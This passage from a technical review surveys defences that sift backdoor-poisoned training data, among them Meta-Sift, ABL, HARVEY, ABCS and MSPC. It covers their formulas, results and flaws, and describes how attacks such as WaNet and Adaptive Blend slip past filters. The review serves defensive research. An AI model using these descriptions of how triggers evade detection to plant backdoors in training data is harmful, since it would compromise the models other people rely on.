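1. **Virtual update.** Compute each image's loss and weight, and take a trial training step: θ′ = θ − (α/*n*) Σ *w*ᵢ∇*L*ᵢ(θ). Here θ is the classifier's parameters, *n* is the batch size, α is the step size and ∇*L*ᵢ is the gradient of image *i*'s loss.
2. **Gradient sampling.** Choose which of the classifier's last layers to use in the next step.
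3. **Meta-update.** Work out how a change in the weight network would have changed θ′, and through it the loss on the low-weight images. Adjust the weight network accordingly.
4. **Actual update.** Discard θ′, recompute the weights with the adjusted network and take the real training step from θ.

To save compute, the trial step replaces solving the inner problem exactly, which would mean training a classifier to completion every time the weights changed.

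The third step is easier to understand if the weights are treated as free numbers. A small increase in the weight of image *j* changes the outer total at a rate of approximately

−*L*ⱼ − (α/*n*) Σᵢ (1 − *w*ᵢ) ∇*L*ᵢ · ∇*L*ⱼ.

The first term appears because image *j* moves partly out of the held-out part, so less of its loss counts there. The second appears because training more on *j* lowers the loss on any held-out image whose gradient points in a similar direction. The outer total therefore rises most when the weights fall for images with a high loss and for images that help the model with those already held out. A poisoned image often fits both descriptions, since it shares a trigger with other poisoned images. However, the weight network can only raise or lower the weight of all images within a range of losses, not of individual images.

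Zeng and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about the direction of this step. It states the outer problem as a maximisation, which requires adding the gradient, but its formula for updating the weight network subtracts it. Applied literally to the outer total, the formula would tend to raise the weights of high-loss images, the opposite of what the method needs. The printed formula may be missing a minus sign, since deep-learning software minimises by default and programmers often maximise a total by subtracting the gradient of its negative. The guide to the code doesn't mention the sign, so anyone rebuilding Meta-Sift should check the code itself before relying on the printed formula.

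The second step saves time. An exact meta-update would involve inverting the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column for every parameter in the classifier. *Faster Meta Update Strategy for Noise-Robust Deep Learning* (2021) introduced FaMUS, a faster approximation that works layer by layer. In tests on data with wrong labels, it cut training time by two-thirds with similar or better accuracy. Meta-Sift uses the gradient sampler from FaMUS. For each of the last layers, a small two-layer network takes the gradient as input and outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the meta-update uses only the layers that score above 0.5. Each layer needs its own sampler because gradients differ in size between layers. The samplers are trained with the rest of the sifter on the same outer objective.

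### Perturbing the images and averaging the weights

A single sifter's results depend on the random order of its batches, so Zeng and colleagues train five, each with a different random seed. Each sifter gets its own copy of the dataset, in which every image is cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred with random settings. The sifter assigns a weight to each image in its copy, and an image's final score is the average of its five weights.

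Suppose that across five copies, a clean image gets weights of 0.97, 0.95, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.98, and a poisoned one gets 0.99, 0.98, 0.35, 0.97 and 0.41. The poisoned image has the higher weight in three of the five copies, but its average is 0.74, against 0.96 for the clean image. Zeng and colleagues expect this pattern because earlier research found that a model's predictions for clean images tend to stay the same after small random changes.

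They measured how much the perturbations help on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets attack that poisoned 5% of the dataset and labelled every poisoned image "dog". The table gives the size of the largest subset, with equal numbers from each class, that they could select before any poison appeared in it.

| Perturbation | Largest completely clean subset |
|---|---|
| None | 280 |
| Vertical flip only | 150 |
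| Horizontal flip only | 1,780 |
| Crop and blur | 4,990 |
| Standard settings | 5,170 |

Without perturbations, a base set of 1,000 images would have contained poison, so Meta-Sift clearly needs them, at least against this attack. Zeng and colleagues write that the perturbations do not explain why Meta-Sift beats the outlier scores, and they have some evidence for this. Adding the same perturbations to the five scores helped two and hurt three, and the best yielded only 150 clean images.

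The perturbations probably help by breaking the trigger. Because the classifier warms up on poisoned data, it may already have started to learn the backdoor, which would give poisoned images a low loss and a high weight. Flipping an image horizontally moves a small patch to a place where the model hasn't learned to respond to it. The image is then just a cat labelled "dog", which has a high loss, while a flipped picture of a real dog still looks like a dog. A vertical flip also moves the patch, but it turns the dogs upside down, which would explain why it did worse than no perturbation. If this is right, perturbations should help less against clean-label attacks, because those images are still correctly labelled when the trigger stops working.

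More sifters also help, up to a point. In the same setting, one sifter found 1,550 clean images, three found 2,740 and five found 5,170. Ten sifters took twice as much work as five but found only 160 more images, for a total of 5,330.

### How pure the selected images are

Zeng and colleagues used Meta-Sift to select 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 from each class, under the same 12 attacks they used to test the outlier scores. They ran it three times against each attack, and it never selected a poisoned image. The normalised corruption ratio was therefore always 0%, compared with only once in 60 attempts using the outlier scores.

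Eight of the attacks poisoned a single class, so they tested Meta-Sift on only 100 of the 1,000 images it selected. The other 900 came from classes with no poison. Luck still can't explain the results, because even when only 10% of the class was poisoned, 100 images drawn from it at random would all be clean only about once in 38,000 tries. The other four attacks poisoned 20% of the whole dataset, so any of the 1,000 selected images could have been poisoned.

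The selected sets stayed completely clean when Zeng and colleagues raised the poison rate to 40%. At 50%, where clean images are no longer the majority, Meta-Sift failed against all 12 attacks, with average normalised corruption ratios between 24% and 63%. This was still better than chance, but 12% to 32% of the selected images that could have been poisoned were poisoned. Zeng and colleagues also tried two attacks designed to fool Meta-Sift, and neither got any poison into the selected images.

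CIFAR-10's classes are equal in size, but those in real datasets often aren't. Zeng and colleagues therefore ran 11 attacks on GTSRB and nine on PubFig, a collection of photographs of 83 people's faces. Class sizes vary widely in both datasets, so the team drew from each class in proportion to its size. Every base set of 1,000 was again free of poison.

Their results on ImageNet were perfect too, but cover only a small part of it. ImageNet has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, and Zeng and colleagues found that sifting them all at once took too much compute, because a dataset of that size needs a large classifier. They instead picked three separate groups of ten classes at random and ran nine attacks on each. For larger datasets, they propose sifting one such group at a time.

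These three groups contain 3% of the classes and are probably easier to sift than the full dataset. Ten random ImageNet classes tend to look quite different from one another, but the full dataset includes many dog breeds that even a good model confuses. A half-trained classifier would have a high loss on many clean pictures of those breeds, so poisoned pictures would stand out less. Sifting in small groups avoids this problem only if similar classes end up in different groups.

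### What happens when the subset grows

Purity falls as the defender selects more images, faster for some attacks than for others. On GTSRB, Meta-Sift could select about 4,000 clean images, or 10% of the dataset, when the attacker had relabelled signs from one class as another. Against Narcissus, purity stayed high only up to about 2,000 images, or 5%. Against BadNets, Meta-Sift separated almost all the clean images from the poisoned ones.

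Zeng and colleagues explain the difference by noting that traffic signs of one type look much alike and quite unlike other types, so an image with the wrong label has a very high loss. Narcissus leaves the labels correct, and the loss rises much less. This matches the ten-image example, in which the losses from a clean-label attack were the easiest to confuse with those of rare clean images.

The near-perfect separation against BadNets doesn't carry over to CIFAR-10. The largest completely clean subset there had 5,170 images, only about 11% of the 47,500 clean images. Pictures of dogs vary much more than pictures of one traffic sign, and the sifters apparently gave many genuine dog pictures worse scores than the best-hidden poisoned images.

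A high score from Meta-Sift is therefore good evidence that an image is clean, but a middling score is weak evidence either way. That would also explain Han and colleagues' poor results with the lowest-ranked images, most of which may be clean but unusual or hard to classify.

### Base sets in use

A sifted base set is useful only if other defences work with it. Zeng and colleagues tested four defences with three kinds of base set: one known to be clean, one drawn at random from the poisoned data, and one selected by Meta-Sift. The table shows averages over five attacks, or two for MNTD.

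| Defence | What the figures measure | Clean base set | Random base set | Sifted base set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Poisoned images detected (higher is better) | 97.8% | 31.0% | 96.7% |
| MNTD | Area under the ROC curve (higher is better) | 99.5% | 48.6% | 99.7% |
| Neural Cleanse | Attack success rate (lower is better) | 17.9% | 64.6% | 16.4% |
| I-BAU | Attack success rate (lower is better) | 11.4% | 96.1% | 6.7% |

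The sifted sets worked about as well as clean ones, and far better than random ones. The largest loss was with the frequency detector, whose detection of one attack fell from 99.99% to 95.38%. On data with wrong labels, MW-Net and FaMUS also reached about the same accuracy with a sifted base set as with a clean one. FaMUS has a version that needs no base set, but Zeng and colleagues found it used seven times as much computation.

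Neural Cleanse did slightly better with the sifted set than with a random clean set against all five attacks, and I-BAU did better against four of the five. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this is because Meta-Sift picks images that the model still recognises after random changes. Such images are hard to misclassify, so a defence that searches for the trigger has to reconstruct it more accurately before the reconstructed trigger works on them. They checked this by pasting Neural Cleanse's reconstructed triggers onto clean images and measuring how strongly the triggers pushed the model towards the attacker's class. The average loss for that class was 0.277 with sifted base sets and 0.332 with random clean ones, where lower means a more accurate trigger. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is modest and averaged over only five runs.

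The same preference could also be a disadvantage. A base set of easily recognised images contains few hairless dogs, so a defence that retrains a model on it might make the model worse at recognising them. Zeng and colleagues report attack success rates for Neural Cleanse and I-BAU but not clean accuracy, which would show such damage. A frequency detector that learns what clean images look like from this set might also misjudge images that are harder to recognise, although its results here were good.

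### Choosing the settings without knowing the attack

Meta-Sift doesn't assume a particular attack, but a defender has to choose several settings to suit the dataset: the length of the warm-up, the batch size, the number of layers for the meta-update and the learning rate of the weight network. Zeng and colleagues warn users to choose these carefully on a new dataset. For example, small batches may work better on low-resolution images, and large datasets need a low learning rate to prevent overfitting.

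A defender can't tune the settings by checking the selected images for poison, because they don't know which images are poisoned. Zeng and colleagues suggest making a copy of the dataset and poisoning 10% of it with Narcissus, the stealthiest effective attack they had found. The defender knows where this added poison is, so they can adjust the settings until Meta-Sift selects none of it, then use the same settings on the original data.

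This is a sensible test, but it only measures how well Meta-Sift avoids Narcissus. The original poison is still in the copy, and the defender can't see whether Meta-Sift selects any of it. Zeng and colleagues expect settings that work against Narcissus to work against other attacks too, since most are easier to detect. That seems reasonable for the attacks they tested, but an unknown attack could be hard to detect for a different reason.

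### Why the result is a base set and not a training set

Zeng and colleagues name two main limitations of Meta-Sift. It needs a lot of memory because it keeps several sifters and several altered copies of the data, although it runs in minutes on the datasets they used. The clean subset it selects is also small. They are confident that it can select about 5% of a dataset across different attacks, which is enough for most defences that need a base set but too little to train a good model on directly. On CIFAR-10, 5% is 2,500 images, or 250 per class.

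They leave larger subsets and data other than images to future work. A defender who wants a trained model can use the 5% as a base set for another defence, as in the tests above. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* instead makes the splitting part of training. Its method, ASD, keeps one pool of data that it treats as clean and another that it treats as polluted, and moves examples between them as the model improves. It bases some of these moves on the loss and others on a test inspired by meta-learning. ASD defended models against six backdoor attacks on several image datasets. Like EPIC, however, it aims to stop an attack, and it can do so even when some poison remains in its clean pool.

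## Using how quickly examples are learned

A model learns some training examples faster than others. It often fits backdoored examples within the first few epochs, while many clean ones take much longer. Several methods use this difference to split a poisoned dataset. Their purpose is to train a model without a backdoor, so they need far more clean data than the small base sets that Meta-Sift selects.

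### Why models learn backdoors early

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn and tracked the average loss on clean and poisoned images during training. For all nine attacks, the loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones over the first few epochs. For six of them, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs.

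A model can learn backdoored images faster than clean ones because it only has to learn that a yellow square means "dog", rather than learn about fur, snouts and many different poses. Li and colleagues argue that attackers can't easily avoid this. If a trigger is hard to learn, the attack either works less well or needs more poisoned images, which make it easier to notice. In their tests, the loss on backdoored images fell fastest for the attacks with the highest success rates, and it fell faster when they raised the poison rate.

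Li and colleagues warn that deleting the images with the lowest loss after about five epochs doesn't work. Poisoned images have a low loss on average, but some still have a high loss, so the filter would miss them, and several attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. Waiting longer doesn't help, because after about 20 epochs many clean images have a low loss too.

### Anti-backdoor learning

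Li and colleagues' method, ABL, tries to widen the gap. Ordinary training keeps lowering the loss on every image, but ABL lowers an image's loss ℓ only while it is above a threshold γ, and raises it when it falls below. It does this by minimising sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ. Li and colleagues set γ to 0.5, which is the loss when the model gives an image's label a probability of about 61%.

The loss on clean images should then stay near the threshold. The same rule applies to poisoned images, but Li and colleagues expect their loss to fall so quickly that it drops below the threshold anyway. After this early phase, ABL isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss and treats them as poisoned. It continues to train on the other 99% while raising the loss on the isolated images, so that the model unlearns the link between the trigger and the class.

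ABL is designed to find poisoned examples rather than clean ones. If an attacker has poisoned 5,000 of 50,000 images, ABL isolates only 500. Even if all 500 are poisoned, 4,500 of the remaining 49,500 are too, which is 9.1%, or a normalised corruption ratio of 91%. The 99% of images that ABL treats as clean therefore can't serve as a clean subset. The defence can still work, because a few hundred examples of the trigger may be enough to unlearn it, and Li and colleagues report success even when half the data was poisoned.

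The threshold also works better against some attacks than others. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, re-tested ABL and chose the best of six values of γ for each attack, which a real defender couldn't do. Even so, WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, succeeded 56% of the time on CIFAR-10 with a standard network. In later tests with γ fixed at 0.5, WaNet's success rate averaged 60% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, so ABL stopped the attack in some runs and failed almost completely in others.

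### Why one loss threshold cannot serve every attack

Backdoored and mislabelled images can both have wrong labels, but they lie at opposite ends of the loss scale. Suppose a model has trained for five epochs and the defender looks at four images labelled "dog". The probabilities below are invented.

| Image labelled "dog" | Probability the model gives to "dog" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cat with a yellow square (backdoored) | 98% | 0.02 |
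| Typical dog | 80% | 0.22 |
| Hairless dog | 25% | 1.39 |
| Cat without a trigger (mislabelled) | 3% | 3.51 |

If the defender keeps only images with a loss above 0.5, they remove the backdoored cat but keep the mislabelled one. If they keep only images below 0.5, the reverse happens. Keeping only images with losses between 0.1 and 3 would work here, but the defender would have to know where to set both limits. If the trigger were subtle or the poison rare, the backdoored cat might still have a loss of 0.5 at this point, and the defender would keep it.

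This is why the early-loss score that Zeng and colleagues tested did so badly against random label changes: it keeps the images with the highest loss after five epochs. Its subset of CIFAR-10, about 90% poison, had a normalised corruption ratio of 451%. On three ten-class subsets of ImageNet with 20% of the labels changed, between 47% and 73% of the selected images were mislabelled. (The 733% for early loss in the earlier table of outlier scores must be an error in the published results. That attack also poisoned 20% of the data, so even a selection made up entirely of poison would score only 500%.)

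The score was also no better than chance against BadNets. Li and colleagues' warning about averages seems to apply here, because a sifter takes only the images at the very top of the ranking, and the average loss of poisoned images does little to predict which of them end up there.

### HARVEY: learning the poison first

Earlier methods mostly tried to train a clean model and use it to recognise clean images. Zhao and Wressnegger's 2025 method, HARVEY, instead trains a model to be as heavily backdoored as possible. They argue that this is much easier because the backdoor is simpler to learn. Images that the backdoored model fits well are probably poisoned, and the rest are probably clean.

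HARVEY scores images with the reverse cross-entropy loss. This swaps the roles of label and prediction in ordinary cross-entropy, so it takes the logarithm of the label and weights it by the model's probabilities. The label has a probability of 1 for the given class and 0 for every other class, and the logarithm of 0 is undefined, so the formula replaces 0 with a tiny number ε. With *C* = −ln ε, and *p* as the probability that the model gives to the image's label, the loss simplifies to

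*C*(1 − *p*).

This is 0 when the model assigns the label a probability of 100%, and *C* when it assigns 0%. HARVEY splits the data at the midpoint, *C*/2, where *p* equals 50%.

Zhao and Wressnegger credit much of HARVEY's success to this loss. However, ordinary cross-entropy also depends only on *p*, so both losses rank images in the same order. A cross-entropy threshold of ln 2, or 0.69, would give the same split as *C*/2. In their comparison, they instead set the cross-entropy threshold at 5.0, so an image counted as clean only if the backdoored model gave its label a probability below 0.7%. Clean accuracy fell from about 93% to between 84% and 90% because the method discarded too many clean images. That drop probably reflects the threshold more than the loss. In practice, the reverse loss helps because its fixed range makes a sensible threshold obvious.

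The paper's settings are also slightly inconsistent. Zhao and Wressnegger give ε as 10⁻⁵ and the threshold *C*/2 as about 4.6052. But *C* is −ln ε, so ε = 10⁻⁵ gives a *C* of 11.51 and a threshold of 5.76. The stated threshold fits ε = 10⁻⁴, which gives a *C* of 9.21. Their loss plots, which end at 10, also fit that value. Anyone who rebuilds HARVEY should compute *C*/2 from their own ε, because then the choice of ε doesn't affect the split. Using 10⁻⁵ with a threshold of 4.6052 would move the dividing line from *p* = 50% to *p* = 60%.

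HARVEY works in four stages:

1. **First split.** Train a model on all the data for 20 epochs. Call the half of the images with the lowest loss suspect and the other half clean.
2. **Learning the backdoor.** Discard that model and start a new one. In each of 20 rounds, train it for ten epochs on suspect images, then for one epoch raise its loss on the supposedly clean images that it still classifies correctly. Score the whole dataset again, split it at *C*/2, and use the lowest-loss half of the new suspects for the next round of training.
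3. **Second split.** Take the suspects from the last round and score them with the model from the first round. Return those with a high loss to the clean part.
4. **Final training.** Train an ordinary model from scratch on the clean part.

The first split only has to be roughly right. If 5,000 of 50,000 images are poisoned and all of them fall into the low-loss half, 20% of the suspects are poisoned, twice the share in the full dataset. A model trained on these suspects learns the backdoor more strongly, so the next split separates the poison better. The unlearning step speeds this up by making the model forget what ordinary images look like. Without it, clean accuracy in the final model fell to between 81% and 88%. During training, HARVEY uses ABL's rule with a much lower threshold, γ = 0.01, to keep the model from memorising the clean images still among the suspects. It also adds a few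 images from any class that has nearly disappeared, so that every class keeps at least 1% of its original size.

By the end, the rounds have biased the model so strongly towards the attacker's class that most clean images of that class have a low loss too. If that class is "airplane", the suspects contain most of the real airplanes as well as the poison, and a final model trained without them would recognise airplanes poorly. The second split therefore uses the model from the first round, which is less biased and can still tell real airplanes from poisoned images. Zhao and Wressnegger found that using the model from the ninth round instead lowered clean accuracy.

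### What HARVEY keeps

The table gives HARVEY's results on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the dataset poisoned, or half of the target class for Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack. Trojan uses a small patch computed to activate the network strongly, Blend overlays a faint picture on the whole image, and IAB generates a different trigger for each image. Without a defence, every attack succeeded at least 99.9% of the time. Zhao and Wressnegger don't state how many images HARVEY kept, so the first two columns are derived from the detection rates they report.

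| Attack | Images kept (of 50,000) | Poisoned among them | Clean accuracy without defence | Clean accuracy with HARVEY | Attack success rate with HARVEY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 41,000 | 0 | 93.8% | 93.3% | 0.6% |
| Trojan | 43,300 | 9 | 93.6% | 94.0% | 0.9% |
| Blend | 42,800 | 0 | 94.0% | 93.4% | 0.6% |
| Clean-label | 45,900 | 2 | 94.3% | 93.5% | 0.5% |
| IAB | 42,600 | 0 | 93.6% | 93.1% | 0.8% |
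| WaNet | 42,700 | 73 | 93.4% | 93.6% | 1.2% |

HARVEY therefore kept 91% to 97% of the clean images and discarded between 1,600 and 4,000. Even for WaNet, only 0.17% of the images it kept were poisoned, a normalised corruption ratio of 1.7%. This subset is much larger than the one Meta-Sift aims for, but it is not always perfectly clean.

The results on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 images in 200 classes, support the claim that poison is easier to learn than clean data. An earlier method, DBD, learns features without labels, trains briefly on the labels, and then keeps the half of the dataset with the lowest loss as clean. Against the five attacks that poisoned 10% of Tiny-ImageNet, the half that DBD kept was 19% to 20% poison, so it contained nearly all of the poison. The part that HARVEY kept was never more than 0.06% poison.

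### Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection: keeping what the model is unsure about

HARVEY labels every image as clean or poisoned, but clean images that are easy to learn can be hard to tell from poisoned ones. Zhao and Wressnegger's 2026 method, Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection (ABCS), avoids having to separate them by selecting a coreset, a subset that trains a model about as well as the full dataset. One common way to choose a coreset is to keep the examples a model is least sure about, since it has little left to learn from the others. Models quickly become sure of backdoored images, so this should exclude most of them, along with many easy clean images that the final model doesn't need.

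ABCS measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ, where *p*ₖ is the probability the model gives to class *k*. Entropy is 0 when the model gives one class a probability of 1, and highest when it gives all classes the same probability. Unlike the loss, entropy doesn't depend on the image's label.

Entropy from a single epoch is unreliable. Zhao and Wressnegger used it to choose 40% of a CIFAR-10 dataset with 5% poison, and the amount of poison in that subset varied a lot from one epoch to the next. The problem got worse late in training, when the model's predictions for most clean images also had low entropy. ABCS therefore averages the entropy over many epochs. It first rescales the values in each epoch so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, which keeps epochs with generally high entropy from dominating the average.

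Suppose a model has three classes, and the defender tracks a clean picture of an unusual dog and a backdoored picture of a cat for three epochs. The probabilities and the range of entropies in each epoch are invented.

| Epoch | Range in dataset | Clean dog: probabilities | Entropy | Rescaled | Backdoored cat: probabilities | Entropy | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 to 1.10 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.03 | 0.86 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
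| 2 | 0.10 to 1.10 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

For example, the clean dog's rescaled entropy in the first epoch is (1.03 − 0.60) / (1.10 − 0.60) = 0.86. Its cumulative entropy over the three epochs is (0.86 + 0.80 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.82. The backdoored cat's is (0.70 + 0.29 + 0.11) / 3 = 0.37. The two images were fairly close after one epoch, but the average separates them clearly. A typical dog that the model learned as quickly as the backdoored cat would also score about 0.37, and ABCS would discard both.

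### How ABCS sets the size of the subset

ABCS begins with ten warm-up epochs on the whole dataset to decide how many images to keep. It calculates the average rescaled entropy of the images that the model classifies correctly and counts how many images in the dataset score above this average. That count becomes the size of the subset.

The average leaves out misclassified images because the model hasn't learned them yet. These images tend to have high entropy, so including them would raise the average and shrink the subset. Leaving them out matters most on difficult datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet under the Blend attack, including misclassified images cut the subset from 82% of the data to 49%, and clean accuracy from 61% to 39%.

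The share of data the rule keeps seems to depend mainly on how hard the dataset is. Under the same attack, ABCS kept 33% of the GTSRB traffic signs, 54% of CIFAR-10 and 82% of Tiny-ImageNet. The defender doesn't have to guess the poison rate, but can't infer much about it from the size of the subset.

### Making uncertain images more uncertain

ABCS then trains for another 40 epochs. After each one, it makes the model partly unlearn the images with above-average entropy by using smoothed labels, which spread most of the probability evenly over all classes. With ten classes and Zhao and Wressnegger's smoothing factor of 0.9, a picture of a dog gets a target of 19% for "dog" and 9% for each other class. The entropy of this target is 98% of the maximum, so training on it lowers the model's confidence but still leaves the right class slightly more probable than the others.

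ABL and HARVEY unlearn by raising the loss. The loss has no upper limit, so raising it can badly damage the model. ABCS instead uses smoothed labels, which give the model a fixed target. It also unlearns at a tenth of the normal learning rate and penalises large changes to the model's parameters.

Most of the images in this step are clean, so it raises their entropy and leaves most poisoned images alone. ABCS then records every image's entropy and starts the next epoch. At the end, it selects the images with the highest cumulative entropy and trains a new model on them from scratch. It doesn't take equal numbers from each class, because that could force it to accept more images from the poisoned class.

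The unlearning step isn't always necessary. Cumulative entropy alone produced an almost clean subset against Blend, but not against WaNet, because the model learns the WaNet backdoor more slowly. Both the warm-up and the unlearning reduced the amount of poison in the WaNet subset.

### How ABCS and HARVEY compare

Zhao and Wressnegger tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the dataset poisoned, or half the target class for the clean-label attack. They added three attacks not in the 2025 paper. ISSBA hides a different invisible trigger in each image, and Low Frequency uses a smooth trigger without the sharp edges that frequency detectors pick up. Adaptive Blend puts random pieces of a faint trigger into the training images and uses a stronger trigger once the model is in use. The figures are averages over five runs. Without a defence, clean accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.7%, and every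 attack succeeded at least 95% of the time.

| Attack | ABCS: share of data kept | ABCS: poison in kept part | ABCS: clean accuracy | ABCS: attack success rate | HARVEY: clean accuracy | HARVEY: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 54.5% | 0.00% | 94.4% | 1.0% | 93.9% | 1.1% |
| Blend | 53.9% | 0.00% | 94.6% | 0.8% | 94.1% | 0.9% |
| Clean-label | 54.5% | 0.00% | 94.5% | 0.9% | 93.9% | 0.5% |
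| IAB | 54.9% | 0.01% | 94.3% | 1.2% | 93.5% | 2.0% |
| WaNet | 57.8% | 0.20% | 94.1% | 0.9% | 93.5% | 1.8% |
| ISSBA | 54.0% | 0.00% | 94.7% | 1.2% | 93.4% | 1.3% |
| Low Frequency | 54.9% | 0.19% | 94.1% | 3.0% | 93.4% | 39.6% |
| Adaptive Blend | 56.0% | 0.54% | 94.4% | 5.7% | 93.6% | 75.4% |

ABCS kept roughly 26,000 to 29,000 images. The count is approximate because the paper defines the share kept in two ways, as a fraction of the whole dataset and as a fraction of its clean part. Models trained on these images were about as accurate as models trained on everything, so the easy images that ABCS discards seem to be dispensable on CIFAR-10. Both methods take less than twice as long as ordinary training.

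The two methods did about equally well against the first six attacks, but HARVEY did far worse against the last two. Its 39.6% for Low Frequency has a standard deviation of 51 points, which is consistent with it failing completely in about two of the five runs. On GTSRB, HARVEY let both attacks succeed more than 96% of the time, while ABCS held them to 1.5% and 7.9%.

HARVEY's repeated rounds may be the reason. If the model doesn't learn the backdoor early, the first split puts much of the poison into the supposedly clean half. HARVEY then makes the model unlearn the backdoor it is supposed to learn, and later rounds build on that mistake. ABCS trains on the whole dataset in every epoch and fixes the split only at the end.

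Having a few clean images doesn't necessarily solve the problem. ASD, the method that moves images between a clean and a polluted pool, starts with ten clean images per class, but in Zhao and Wressnegger's tests, the Adaptive Blend attack still succeeded 35% of the time against it, and the WaNet attack 17%.

ABCS was also less reliable when poison was rare. At a poison rate of 1%, the model learned the backdoor more slowly and some poisoned images got into the subset, although the attack success rate stayed below 5%. In a small test on classifying sentences as positive or negative, ABCS reduced the attack success rate to 4.9% for a backdoor triggered by a rare word and to 12.7% for one triggered by sentence structure.

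Zhao and Wressnegger designed both methods and ran all of these comparisons. In 2025, HARVEY stopped every attack they tried, but a year later they found two that it didn't stop. ABCS might also show weaknesses once other researchers try new attacks on it.

Like the filtered data, these subsets are better suited to training than to use as base sets. A hundred images drawn at random from the Adaptive Blend subset would all be clean only about 58% of the time. A defender could draw only from the images with the highest cumulative entropy, but Zhao and Wressnegger don't report what fraction of those images is clean.

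### The cost of keeping uncertain examples

Both methods assume that poison is easy to learn, which is reasonable for most backdoors but wrong for many mislabelled images. For example, if a picture of a cat is labelled "dog" and has no trigger, HARVEY's backdoored model gives "dog" a low probability, so HARVEY would count the picture as clean.

ABCS's behaviour is harder to predict because entropy is computed without the label. If the model confidently classifies the mislabelled cat as a cat, the entropy is low and ABCS discards the image. But training on wrong labels tends to make a model's predictions on those images less confident, and ABCS would then keep them. When Zhao and Wressnegger tested this weakness by giving some backdoored images random labels, the entropy gap between poisoned and clean images shrank or even reversed early in training.

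ABCS could therefore make ordinary label errors more common in the subset it keeps than in the full dataset. If 5% of a dataset's labels are wrong, and ABCS keeps all of those images in a subset with 55% of the data, about 9% of the subset's labels are wrong. The unlearning step could add to the problem because it raises the entropy of images that the model was already unsure about, whether they are unusual or mislabelled.

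Neither paper tests an attack that changes only labels, so their results don't show how large the effect is. Random label changes are the clearest risk, since they give the model no simple rule to learn. The risk from FLIP is harder to judge, because its label changes imitate the effect of a trigger and the model might learn some of them early.

This limitation is acceptable to a defender who worries only about backdoors, but one who doesn't know what kind of attack to expect can't assume that either method will work, even though both run without any knowledge of the trigger, the target class or the poison rate. Methods designed for wrong labels don't solve this problem on their own, because many of them treat the images that a model learns first as clean, and those are the most likely to contain a backdoor.

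## Checking how examples behave across layers, perturbations and training

A poisoned image can have the same loss as a clean one, or similar features in a network's last layer, and still behave differently in an earlier layer, in the later epochs of training, or when the defender alters the image. Scaled prediction consistency, FLARE and Telltale use such differences to flag poisoned examples and keep the rest, while Topological Invariance Sifting uses them to pick clean examples directly.

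### Amplifying the image

Scaled prediction consistency starts with a model trained on the poisoned data. The defender multiplies every pixel value in an image by 2, then by 3, and so on up to 12, capping values at the maximum. The score is the share of these 11 brighter copies that the model puts in the same class as the original. Brightening soon makes a cat unrecognizable, but a trigger may still work, so a high score suggests that the image is poisoned.

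Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, found that this simple version often fails. Some triggers vanish when their pixels reach the maximum, and others blend into a background that has turned white. Clean images of dark objects can also be mistaken for poisoned ones, because the objects keep their shape in the brighter copies. Under the Blend attack on CIFAR-10, a random poisoned image scored higher than a random clean one only 50% of the time, no better than chance.

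Their own version, MSPC, adds a mask that hides everything except the part of the picture where the trigger seems to act. The defender doesn't know where that is and has no clean images for comparison, so the method works out the mask and the suspects together:

1. Apply the current mask to every image, darken it slightly so that the trigger survives longer, and make the brighter copies.
2. Score each image by averaging +1 for every copy that keeps the original class and −1 for every copy that doesn't. Images that score above 0 are suspects.
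3. Adjust the mask so that the model's predictions for the suspects change as little as possible, with a penalty for large masks.
4. Repeat, then flag the images that still score above 0.

If eight copies keep the class and three lose it, the score is (8 − 3)/11, or about 0.45, and the method flags the image. With the threshold at 0, the method flags any image when most of its copies keep the class, and the defender doesn't need to guess the poison rate.

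With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, MSPC found at least 99% of the poisoned images under five attacks and 88% under WaNet, but it also flagged 10% to 16% of the clean images. Removing the flagged images under BadNets would discard all 5,000 poisoned images and about 7,000 clean ones. On Tiny-ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, MSPC flagged at most 0.6% of the clean images.

The poisoned examples that MSPC missed could still implant a backdoor. On the ImageNet subset, MSPC detected 93.5% of the Blend images, but the attack still succeeded 89% of the time against a model retrained on the remaining data. After MSPC filtered a WaNet-poisoned CIFAR-10, the attack success rate averaged 33% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 47 points. Those figures fit one run in which the backdoor fully survived and two in which it disappeared.

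The method did worst on DFST, an attack whose trigger changes the style of the whole image. A random poisoned image outscored a random clean one only 57.5% of the time. The method may have failed because a mask can't isolate a trigger that is spread across the whole image.

*Mellivora Capensis* (Pu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also relies on predictions for poisoned images being harder to change, but it uses small adversarial changes instead of brightening. It first picks a few images whose predictions change easily, which are probably clean, and makes the model unlearn them. As in HARVEY, this produces a more strongly backdoored model. The method then counts an image as clean if this model misclassifies it.

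### When the trigger is not easy to learn

*FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) argues that scaled prediction consistency has the same weakness as early-loss methods such as ABL. Both assume that a model learns the link between trigger and label more easily than the ordinary features of an image. This is usually true of an all-to-one backdoor, where every triggered image gets the same label.

In an all-to-all backdoor, the attacker labels each triggered image as the next class in the list. A cat with a yellow square becomes a "deer", and a dog with the same square becomes a "frog". The model still has to recognise the animal to give the attacker's label. In an untargeted backdoor, the attacker gives triggered images random labels, so the trigger isn't tied to any one class.

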